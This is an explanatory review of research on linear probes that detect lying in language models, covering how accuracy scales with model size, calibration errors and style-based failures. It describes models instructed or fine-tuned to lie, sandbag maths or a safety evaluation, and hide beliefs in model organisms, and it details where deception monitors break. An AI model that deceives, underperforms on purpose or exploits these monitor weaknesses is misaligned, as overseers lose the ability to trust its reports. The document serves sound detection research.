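# How probe accuracy for deception and harmful intent changes with model scale, and what that means for training on probes

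## What probes are and how their accuracy is measured

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and returns a score for some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. AI safety researchers became interested in probes because a model's written output may not reveal a lie. The reply "I don't know the answer" reads the same whether or not the model has the answer, but the computation behind it may differ. Probes also need very little compute, because the model already produces its internal numbers as it writes and the probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study of probes in a commercial system, reports that they use far less compute than having a second language model read the text.

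Several studies report that probes separate truth from falsehood, and honesty from deception, more cleanly in larger models. To judge that claim, readers need to know what a probe computes and what its scores measure.

### From activations to a linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the list is a running total of what all the earlier layers have contributed, called the residual stream. Layers pass information forward through this stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes early layers writing features into small parts of the stream and later layers reading them out.

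Activations are the numbers a model computes at each token and layer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), 80 layers, and 8,192 activations per token at each layer. A 100-token reply therefore produces about 65 million activations. Most probes use activations from only one layer.

A linear probe multiplies each of those 8,192 numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

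score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Geometrically, the probe draws one flat boundary through a space of 8,192 dimensions, and the score measures how far a point lies to one side of it. Linear separability is how well one such boundary divides examples of a concept from non-examples. The weights *w* point at right angles to the boundary. When the concept is truth, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls them the "truth direction".

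Researchers find the weights from labelled examples, usually in one of two ways. Logistic regression maps the score to a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts *w* and *b* so that the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The difference-of-means method sets *w* to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples (*w* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻), which requires no fitting.

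*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) argues for using the difference of means, which is simpler than logistic regression. Suppose the model also represents another feature, such as how familiar a statement sounds, along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction. Logistic regression will then learn a direction tilted away from the truth direction, because reducing the other feature's influence widens the gap between the two groups of training examples. The difference of means avoids this tilt. In the paper's experiments, the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well, but pushing a model's activations along the difference-of-means direction had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true than pushing them along the logistic regression direction.

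### The Goldowsky-Dill probe

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, who built it for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its training data are surprisingly plain. They consist of short factual statements, each of which appears twice: once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a set of simple role-playing scenarios.)

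Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe and describe how to train it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The honest instruction reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the deceptive one replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive". Instead of having the model write a reply, the researchers insert the same statement under both instructions and cut it off before the word that would settle whether it is true, as in "The blue whale is the". They record the activations over these shared words and fit a logistic regression to tell which instruction came before them. Papers describe the cut slightly differently. Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens and use all the others. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, drop the last five words and train on the five tokens before the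 cut.

The probe scores every token in a new reply and averages the scores. If the average exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the reply as deceptive. To set the threshold, researchers run the probe on the model's replies to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests unrelated to deception, and choose the value that 1% of those replies exceed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on situations very different from the one-line facts it was trained on. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip and may trade on it against company policy, and its manager then asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Such a difference between a probe's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift, and the probe performed surprisingly well despite it. The reported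 AUROC, a measure of ranking explained below, was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets. At the 1% threshold, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probe variants on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, and found that the wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer explained 2.7%, the choice of training facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The figure for layers may be too low, because the Gemma experiment compared only three of them, and for at least one kind of lie, performance depends entirely on the layer.

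### AUROC, thresholds and false alarms

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to measure linear separability, but acknowledges that a detector in real use would have to meet a strict limit on false alarms.

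At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest replies that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of honest replies that the probe passes. A probe that flags 73% of deceptive replies and passes 99% of honest ones has a balanced accuracy of 86%, and a probe that never flags anything has 50%.

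When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the Goldowsky-Dill method, they could match the published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. The probe classifies a reply by its average score across tokens, so the threshold should be the average score that 1% of Alpaca replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Correcting the calibration lowered the TPR on the Roleplaying test set from 96% to 73.2%.

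A drop in TPR means that the corrected cutoff is higher, so the original one must have had a false positive rate above 1%. This is somewhat surprising because averages vary less than single tokens, so a cutoff taken from tokens would be expected to be too strict. Reply length may be the reason, because a short reply with a high average adds only a few tokens to the original pool but counts as much as a long reply in the corrected version. Cooney and colleagues did not expect such a large effect, and they cite a remark by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that small choices, such as the layer, can greatly change the share of lies caught. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected figure only for Roleplaying, so there is no full replacement for the headline range of 95–99%. The AUROC figures are unaffected because they do not depend on the cutoff.

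A threshold can also fail when the code is correct. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe of the same general type on the same Llama model. They tested it on replies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it demonstrably can answer. At layer 40 the probe reached an AUROC of 0.936, which means the lies mostly scored higher than honest replies to similar questions. But all 139 lies fell below the 1% threshold, which had been set on ordinary chat, so the probe flagged none of them. At layer 20, where an existing benchmark had placed its own probe, the AUROC on these replies was 0.12, which means honest replies mostly scored higher than lies.

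A probe's threshold can also become unreliable when the underlying model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tracked probes that flag prompts and found that routine updates shifted the FPR at a fixed threshold but hardly changed the AUROC. Checking only the AUROC would have missed most of the failures.

Even with a well-placed threshold, most of the replies a probe flags can be honest if lies are rare. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95, and its scores for honest and deceptive replies form two bell curves of equal width. With the threshold set at an FPR of 1%, it catches half of the lies. The table shows the results for 100,000 replies as lies become rarer.

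| Lies among 100,000 replies | Lies caught | Honest replies flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 500 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 100 | 50 | 999 | 5% |

The probe is the same in every row. In the last row, a person checking the alarms would read about twenty honest replies for each lie they found. Raising the cutoff until half of the alarms are real leaves the probe catching only about 7 of the 100 lies.

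The last column is the precision, and it follows from the other rates by a formula, where *π* is the share of lies in the traffic:

precision = *π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR)

Neither AUROC nor balanced accuracy depends on *π*, so neither reveals the problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) give a real example in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Their detectors search records of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. These detectors are not probes, but the same arithmetic applies. When 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of tricky harmless sessions moved its precision between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, by contrast, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data.

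A deception probe's false positive rate (FPR) also depends on how tricky the harmless test cases are. An FPR of 1% on Alpaca, where the requests are about things like recipes and homework, does not measure how often the probe would flag a model that told the truth despite a strong incentive to lie.

### What the probe might be detecting

Suppose a travel assistant tells a user that the last train leaves at nine, when it leaves at eight. "Deception" could refer to several different facts about this reply, and a probe with a high score might be responding to any of them.

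The statement is false, even if the assistant simply had an old timetable. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on truth in this sense, which they define as the factual truth or falsehood of a statement. They chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". This prevents ignorance from affecting the results, but it also means that the models' beliefs match the facts almost everywhere in the data, so these datasets cannot be used to distinguish what is false from what the model believes is false.

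The assistant may also believe that the statement is false. The usual working definition of a model's belief is what it consistently asserts when nothing is pressing it to lie. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. Belief matters because a lie and an honest reply can have the same wording. In the denials that Al Zami and colleagues studied, 78 lies and 112 honest replies used exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," and differed only in whether the model knew the answer.

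Labels for what a model believes are easy to get wrong, though. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when given strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Smith and colleagues think the instruction changed what the model believed. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie, and a researcher who labelled it a lie would have counted a probe's correct answer as an error.

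The labels in the Goldowsky-Dill training data record only whether the assistant was told to deceive. The replies are worded identically under both labels and break off before they become true or false, so the probe can learn only the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues describe the result as a probe for deceptive intent as shaped by the prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that a related set of probes detects when the model is working under deceptive instructions, even if its answer happens to be correct, and cannot tell successful deception from failed deception. Such probes may still be useful, but they can be expected to flag fiction and harmless role-play, as similar probes did in earlier tests that Natarajan and colleagues cite.

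Finally, the assistant may be trying to leave the user stranded. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome, and they distinguish it from habit and acting a part. In one published honesty test, the model plays a secret-service agent who has reason to lie to the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer described a straightened posture and an unwavering gaze, much as a short story would, and it is hard to say whom the model was trying to fool. Experiments to show intent would need to vary what the listener knows and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

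Harm is also distinct from deception. A bluff in a card game is strategic deception that harms nobody, and a model can give accurate help with a weapon without saying anything false. Much of the practical work on harm also concerns the user rather than the model's aims. The Gemini probes, for example, detect harmful requests from users.

AUROC alone does not show which of these a probe has picked up. A test set can distinguish them only if it includes cases where one is present without the others, such as honest mistakes, truthful replies under deceptive instructions, or lies the model was not asked to tell. Most of the evidence on deception probes comes from models that researchers instructed or pressured to lie.

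### Scale, capability and use

The Goldowsky-Dill figures describe one model, so they cannot show a trend. A trend requires many models, ordered either by scale (the number of parameters) or by capability (performance on benchmarks). The two often rise together within a family of models, and people tend to say "larger" for both, but they can rank models very differently across families and years. In the ratings that Cooney and colleagues used for their study of 31 models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 14 on a general index of capability, while Qwen 3.5 4B, a later model with about one seventeenth of the parameters, scores 27. A finding that probes improve with capability therefore does not establish that they improve with size.

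A probe's score can be used to monitor a model or to train it. A monitoring system may send the score to a human reviewer or use it to block a reply, without changing the model's weights. Training uses the score to change the weights, either directly or through labels or rewards. Smith and colleagues list both uses for a reliable deception detector, raising alerts during evaluation and deployment and reducing deception during training. The same probe could serve either purpose, but training on its score changes the model and may change the activations that made the probe accurate.

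Two questions remain. Does the accuracy of probes for deception and harmful intent rise as models grow in size or capability? And if probes do improve, should developers train models on their scores to try to change what the models are disposed to do, or keep the probes out of training so that they can still detect what training failed to fix?

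## The case that deception becomes easier to read in larger models

The first evidence that probes improve with scale came in 2023, from studies of ordinary true and false statements. Later evidence covers lies, in models with up to a trillion parameters. Most of the studies find an improvement, but its size varies between them.

### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared three sizes of Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2 model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They gave each model simple statements and recorded the activations near the end of each sentence, where an earlier experiment had located information about the whole sentence. They plotted these activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Finding those directions doesn't involve the true/false labels, so a visible gap between true and false statements means truth, or something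 close to it, accounts for much of the variation.

The clearest change with model size appeared in two sets of number comparisons, one of the form "x is larger than y" and the other "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, the statements' internal representations clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated within each set, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on "larger" would label true "smaller" statements as false and false ones as true. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along the same direction in both sets.

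Marks and Tegmark call the larger model's notion of truth "more abstract", meaning that one direction works for statements that differ in topic and structure. On a narrow dataset, a less abstract feature can be mistaken for truth. For example, a model might represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. Strong association goes with true statements of the form "Beijing is in China", but with false ones once "not" is added. Something like this seemed to happen in the 13B model. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the opposite direction. The two directions lined up only in later layers.

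Probes also transferred better in the larger models. At 13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, with all three training methods. Knowledge of Spanish alone doesn't explain why a direction learned from numbers works on vocabulary, though larger models probably know more Spanish. The probes also weren't just detecting plausible text, since probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those in which the likelier wording tended to be false.

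A probe can read information that the model itself never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations and watched the output. They asked the model to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE, and shifted the activations for false statements along a probe's direction. Their measure compares the resulting change in the model's answer with the gap between genuinely false and genuinely true statements:

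effect = (shifted false − original false) / (genuine true − original false)

Each term is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones. The effect was 0.85 at 13B and 0.81 at 70B with a difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities and their negations. A direction learned from geography changed how the models judged Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that they use something along that direction.

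Marks and Tegmark's intervention results are weaker evidence about scale. The effect of difference-of-means directions did not grow between 13B and 70B, although the effect of logistic regression directions learned from the cities dataset rose from 0.13 to 0.55. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text also had an effect of 0.70 at 13B, even though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because likely translations are usually correct, but they leave the question open. Their study covers one model family, and it uses only uncontroversial facts, so it cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

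### Deception probes from 0.5B to 176B

*Caught in the Act* (2025) tested probes for deception on six models based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Four were standard chat models with 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters. DeepSeek had further trained the other two, with 1.5B and 7B parameters, to reason step by step. Each model wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and international law. An evaluator model removed arguments that did not follow the instructions, and a logistic regression probe classified the rest from the activations at the final token.

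At 1.5B the probe did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to about 0.8 for the 7B chat model and was about the same for the 14B chat model, despite twice the parameters. The 7B reasoning model reached 0.9, and its gain over the chat model of the same size seems to reflect how DeepSeek trained it.

The researchers also counted the separate directions that carried the information. They trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 such directions in the 3B model and nearly 100 in each of the 14B model and the 7B reasoning model.

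Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) tested the widest range of sizes, 12 models from 0.5B to 176B parameters, in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*. They report about 5% higher AUROC for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a correlation of 0.81. These figures come from a copy of the abstract on Wizwand, an aggregator of papers and benchmark results, and are unconfirmed. If "5%" means five percentage points, the gain over the whole range is about 13 points. A correlation of 0.81 would mean that size accounts for about two thirds of the variation in AUROC between models.

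The same abstract reports that combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on one test of deception and 78% on another. On those tests, the choice of layers mattered far more than a tenfold increase in size. The best layer also differs between models, so if a study probes every model at the same relative depth, one model could seem easier to read only because that depth suits it better. Using one fixed depth is a common simplification. For example, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which uses a probe to help train Llama and Qwen models, takes its activations from the middle layer.

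The size of the gain also depends on the test. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AUROC rose from 0.863 in a 1B Llama model to 0.908 at 3B and 0.936 at 8B. This rise is steeper than the one Nordby and colleagues report, but it holds only when probes are tested on examples from the dataset they were trained on. On a different dataset, the average AUROC across models was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found AUROCs of at least 0.998 at every size of Gemma 3 on clean data, so there was almost no room for accuracy to improve with size.

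### Prompted lies in 31 models

The study by Cooney and colleagues is the strongest evidence for a trend in lying, because it covers 31 recent open-weight models, from 2B to about a trillion parameters, and checks whether each model can correctly answer the questions it lies about. The test set, Varied Deception, uses trivia questions. Each question appears once under a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) that encourages honesty, and once under a system prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role to play or a direct order. There are 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts tell the model to maintain the lie if challenged. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

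They compared four detectors:

- **The Goldowsky-Dill probe**, retrained for each model.
- **A follow-up probe**, called Did-You-Lie. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at its yes or no. Its training data include lies that the model then admits and lies that it denies.
- **An unrelated-questions classifier**, which asks 50 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
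- **A chain-of-thought judge**. GPT-5.5 Pro reads the conversation, including any reasoning that the model wrote before its answer (its chain of thought), but not the system prompt. It then rates how likely it is that the model lied.

All four detectors did better on models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of capability. The rank correlations between the index and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 means the two measures rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. All four correlations were statistically significant.

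The top of that range comes from the judge, not a probe. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives about 0.71 for the judge and a little over 0.5 for each of the two activation probes. Part of the judge's trend arises because some models near the bottom of the index gave it much less to read. Its lowest scores, between 0.53 and 0.60, were on three of these models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the two Gemma 3 models, which do not write a separate chain of thought.

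*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend without a probe, by asking models whether a lie had occurred. The 235B Qwen3 model reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, and smaller models were near chance, although the trend was not perfectly steady. Models did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. Some of the improvement with scale may therefore come from larger models being better at reading transcripts.

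Cooney and colleagues report correlations with capability, not size, but their results for individual models allow a rough comparison by size within a family. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two activation probes and for a version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on the more varied instruction pairs from Natarajan and colleagues.

| Model | Capability index | Goldowsky-Dill probe | Same probe, varied training data | Follow-up probe |
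|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
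| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 37 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 42 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Gemma 4 fits the claim best. Both versions of the Goldowsky-Dill probe improve with each increase in model size, but the follow-up probe is least accurate on the largest model. In Qwen3, accuracy rises steeply up to 14B and then drops at 32B. The capability index hardly changes across that family, so capability does not explain the rise. In Qwen 3.5, the Goldowsky-Dill probe does not improve from 4B to 122B.

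A newer model can be much easier to read than an older one of the same size. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scores 0.64 on Qwen3 4B and 0.89 on Qwen 3.5 4B. If it flags 1% of honest answers in both, it catches about 29% of lies in the older model and about 79% in the newer one. But single comparisons are noisy. Changing only the probe's training data lowered its score on Qwen 3.5 27B from 0.95 to 0.82.

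The trend also doesn't mean that detection is nearly solved in the most capable models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters and the highest index score in the study. It scored the same on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is near the bottom of the index. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, in which a lie detector is one auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, in which it supports confident claims about what a model believes. They consider 0.84 too low for the strong hope.

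### Lies that training instilled

The lies in Varied Deception came from prompts. Developers would worry more about a model that lies because of something it learned in training, and researchers study that case with model organisms. Many existing organisms are flawed tests of lie detection because they may not be lying. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

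They therefore built 13 of their own, using seven hidden behaviours and two closely related models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One organism acts on a fixed belief about the user's gender, another invents citations when the subject is AI safety, and a third deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English. Each reasons about its behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in the visible reply when a user asks about it.

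To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's responses under it, and discarded those whose reasoning showed no sign of the belief. GPT-5.5 made small edits to the remaining responses for consistency. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these responses without the system prompt, so that the behaviour no longer depended on it.

The researchers had trained the reasoning into the models, so it could itself be a reflex. To check, they also tested two of the behaviours on unfamiliar tasks. They asked the gender organisms to translate first-person sentences into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On tasks of this kind, the organisms built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the hidden belief 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so 78% of the time. On 94% of new questions, including ones disguised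 as interview puzzles, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. These results are better evidence of belief than most earlier organisms offer, though they don't prove it.

Three of the four detectors did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies from the same base models, even after being retrained for each organism.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies |
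|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The chain-of-thought judge still scored 0.82, partly because of how the training examples were selected. The judge reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers had kept only examples in which the belief was visible there. A model organism that also hid its belief in its reasoning would not have met their standard.

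The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored only 0.52 on the model organisms, partly because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chat. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.75. That is still below its AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies, so a better threshold would not have fixed the problem completely.

The two tests differed in topic as well as fine-tuning, since Varied Deception asks about trivia and the organisms lie about themselves. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the gender behaviour. The follow-up probe recovered to 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The Goldowsky-Dill probe stayed at 0.50, so it seems to have trouble detecting this kind of lie whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to tell it.

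All 13 organisms have 27B parameters, so the study shows a large gap between prompted and trained lying at one size, but not whether or how that gap changes as models grow. Defenders and sceptics of the trend can both fairly say that nobody has tested it on trained lies.

### Explanations of the trend

Whether probes will also read trained lies more easily in larger models depends on why their scores rise for prompted lies. One explanation, which extends Marks and Tegmark's reading, is that larger models form more abstract concepts, including honesty. If so, probes should transfer better between different kinds of lie as models grow, and other abstract properties should also become easier to read. The second prediction has some support. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, used linear probes on 15 models from 0.27B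 to 70B and found that the models' internal ability to distinguish a test from real use grew with size along a power law.

That result could also arise because larger models usually have more activations per token, which gives a linear probe more inputs to use for any concept. *Caught in the Act* identifies this width as important for its own results, and extra width could also account for some of the additional directions found in larger models. Compressing every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probe would help separate the two explanations, because a trend caused by width alone should then mostly disappear.

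Deception may also be easier to read in larger models because they know more. A model that doesn't know the right answer isn't contradicting anything it knows when it gives a wrong one, so its honest and deceptive replies may look alike internally. *Beyond Liars' Bench* criticises earlier benchmarks for confusing ignorance with deception. If knowledge explains the trend, the trend should shrink when researchers test each model only on facts it knows. Cooney and colleagues did that and still found a trend, so knowledge is unlikely to be the full explanation, though weaker models may be less certain of the answers they get right.

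A model may still need to learn facts before it can separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false, so working out whether one statement is true helps to predict the next. The model memorised facts within a few training steps, but only much later began to separate true from false statements linearly. If large models develop in a similar way, two models with equal knowledge could differ in how easily a probe can detect their lies. However, the experiment followed one small network through training, so it supports this idea only by analogy.

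The remaining explanation is that larger models may be better at lying when told to, which would make the labels in their data more accurate. In *Caught in the Act*, 66.5% of the responses from the 1.5B chat model counted as deceptive, against 79.2% from the 14B model. If these are shares of the responses that were meant to deceive, and the failures stayed in the data labelled as deceptive, a perfect probe would score about 83% at 1.5B and 90% at 14B, given equal numbers of honest and deceptive labels. That seven-point difference is much smaller than the observed rise from about 50% to 80%, and the study also tried to filter out the failures. Mislabelling therefore explains at most a modest part of the rise.

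Compliance could also matter in a subtler way, because a larger model may represent the instruction to deceive more clearly, and a probe trained on such instructions may be detecting the instruction. If so, scores should improve with scale on prompted lies, but little or not at all on lies that no instruction asks for. The poor results on trained organisms fit this prediction, but the prompted gender test does not fit it well. In that test, the prompt explicitly told the model to deny what it knew, and the Goldowsky-Dill probe still missed almost all of the lies.

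Researchers could test these explanations more directly by building belief-verified model organisms at several sizes within one model family. If larger models have a more general concept of honesty, probes should detect trained lies better as size increases. If larger models only represent their instructions more clearly, probes should keep improving on prompted lies but stay near their current level on trained ones.

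## The case that higher scores come from easy tests

Sceptics accept that probe scores rise with model size on many datasets, but they doubt that this means the probes are better at detecting deception. A score can also rise because a larger model represents the experimenter's instructions more clearly, or because the lies in a dataset share some wording that the honest answers lack. A probe that relies on such cues could reach a perfect score and still fail on a different kind of lie.

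### Near-perfect scores at every size

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, by Sachin Kumar, compares four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B) that share nearly the same architecture. The main dataset has 1,000 factual questions. Each model answers every question twice, once with a system prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to give a false answer. A logistic regression probe classifies each reply using the activations at its last token.

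As mentioned earlier, every model reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new questions of the same kind. Scores this close to the maximum (a ceiling effect) are no evidence for or against a trend with model size.

Scores this close to the ceiling also make it hard to choose a layer. Researchers often pick the layer where the probe scores highest, but in every model the AUROC stayed above 0.996 beyond the first 30% of layers, so in practice the choice was close to arbitrary. When Kumar resampled the data to see how stable the best layer was, the 95% interval for the 27B model ran from layer 9 to layer 61, out of 62.

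Probes on all four models also scored above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which is early for a model to have computed a deceptive answer. The probes may be detecting the system prompt there. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers for this reason, but the residual stream carries the output of early layers into later ones, so the exclusion may not remove the problem.

### Answers in the style of a pirate

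Kumar next added one of eight style instructions to both prompts, so that the model answered, for example, honestly or falsely as a pirate. The other styles included Shakespearean, childlike, robotic and sarcastic. The probes were trained only on plain answers. The mean AUROC across the styles was 0.652 at 1B, 0.759 at 4B, 0.609 at 12B and 0.485 at 27B. The probe on the largest model did no better than guessing, even without any attempt to fool it.

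Kumar argues that the probes had learned cues specific to plain answers, and that larger models overwrite more of those cues because they follow style instructions more faithfully. If so, varied training data should fix the problem. To test this, Kumar trained new probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the entire decline with model size.

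The paper's comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In the second experiment, Kumar also retested a probe trained only on plain answers, and it did far better than before. The table gives averages over the same four unseen styles.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training data, original experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Plain training data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
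| Varied training data, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the 27B model, the second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27. The probe's score rose from 0.485 to 0.921 without any varied examples in its training data, which was most of the recovery. Adding varied examples raised it by another 0.062. On childlike answers, the probe trained without varied examples went from 0.441 to 1.000. The 4B scores also changed between the experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why.

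Varied data may also be partly responsible for the better layer, since Kumar reselected the layer during the augmented training. But the collapse at 27B clearly depended on which layer the probe read, and scores on plain answers didn't reveal the problem, because both layers scored above 0.996 on them. In the second experiment, the plain probes scored almost the same at 4B and 27B. So this study is weak evidence that larger models make probes more fragile, and it doesn't show that they make probes more robust.

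### Lies that failed

Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" replies in Kumar's dataset, depending on the model, contain the correct answer. For example, the 4B model was instructed to deceive, but when asked which mammal builds a lodge to store food and rear its young, it still answered that it was the beaver. Kumar kept these replies in the data and labelled them deceptive.

A probe that detects false answers should treat the beaver reply as honest. The probes instead separated failed lies like this one from honest replies about as well as they separated successful lies. For the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.999 on failed lies and 0.998 on successful ones, and for the 27B model it was 0.998 and 1.000.

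The sorting was rough. Kumar counted a lie as successful if the reply didn't contain the exact text of the reference answer, so a reply that set *South Pacific* during "World War II" counted as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". Errors like this would shrink a real difference between the two groups, but they probably wouldn't remove it.

The paper concludes from this check that the probes detect an instruction to deceive, but leaves open whether that means they detect an intention to deceive or just the prompt. Such an intention could be worth monitoring even when the lie fails. But a model that answers correctly despite the prompt may have ignored or declined the instruction, in which case it did not intend to deceive.

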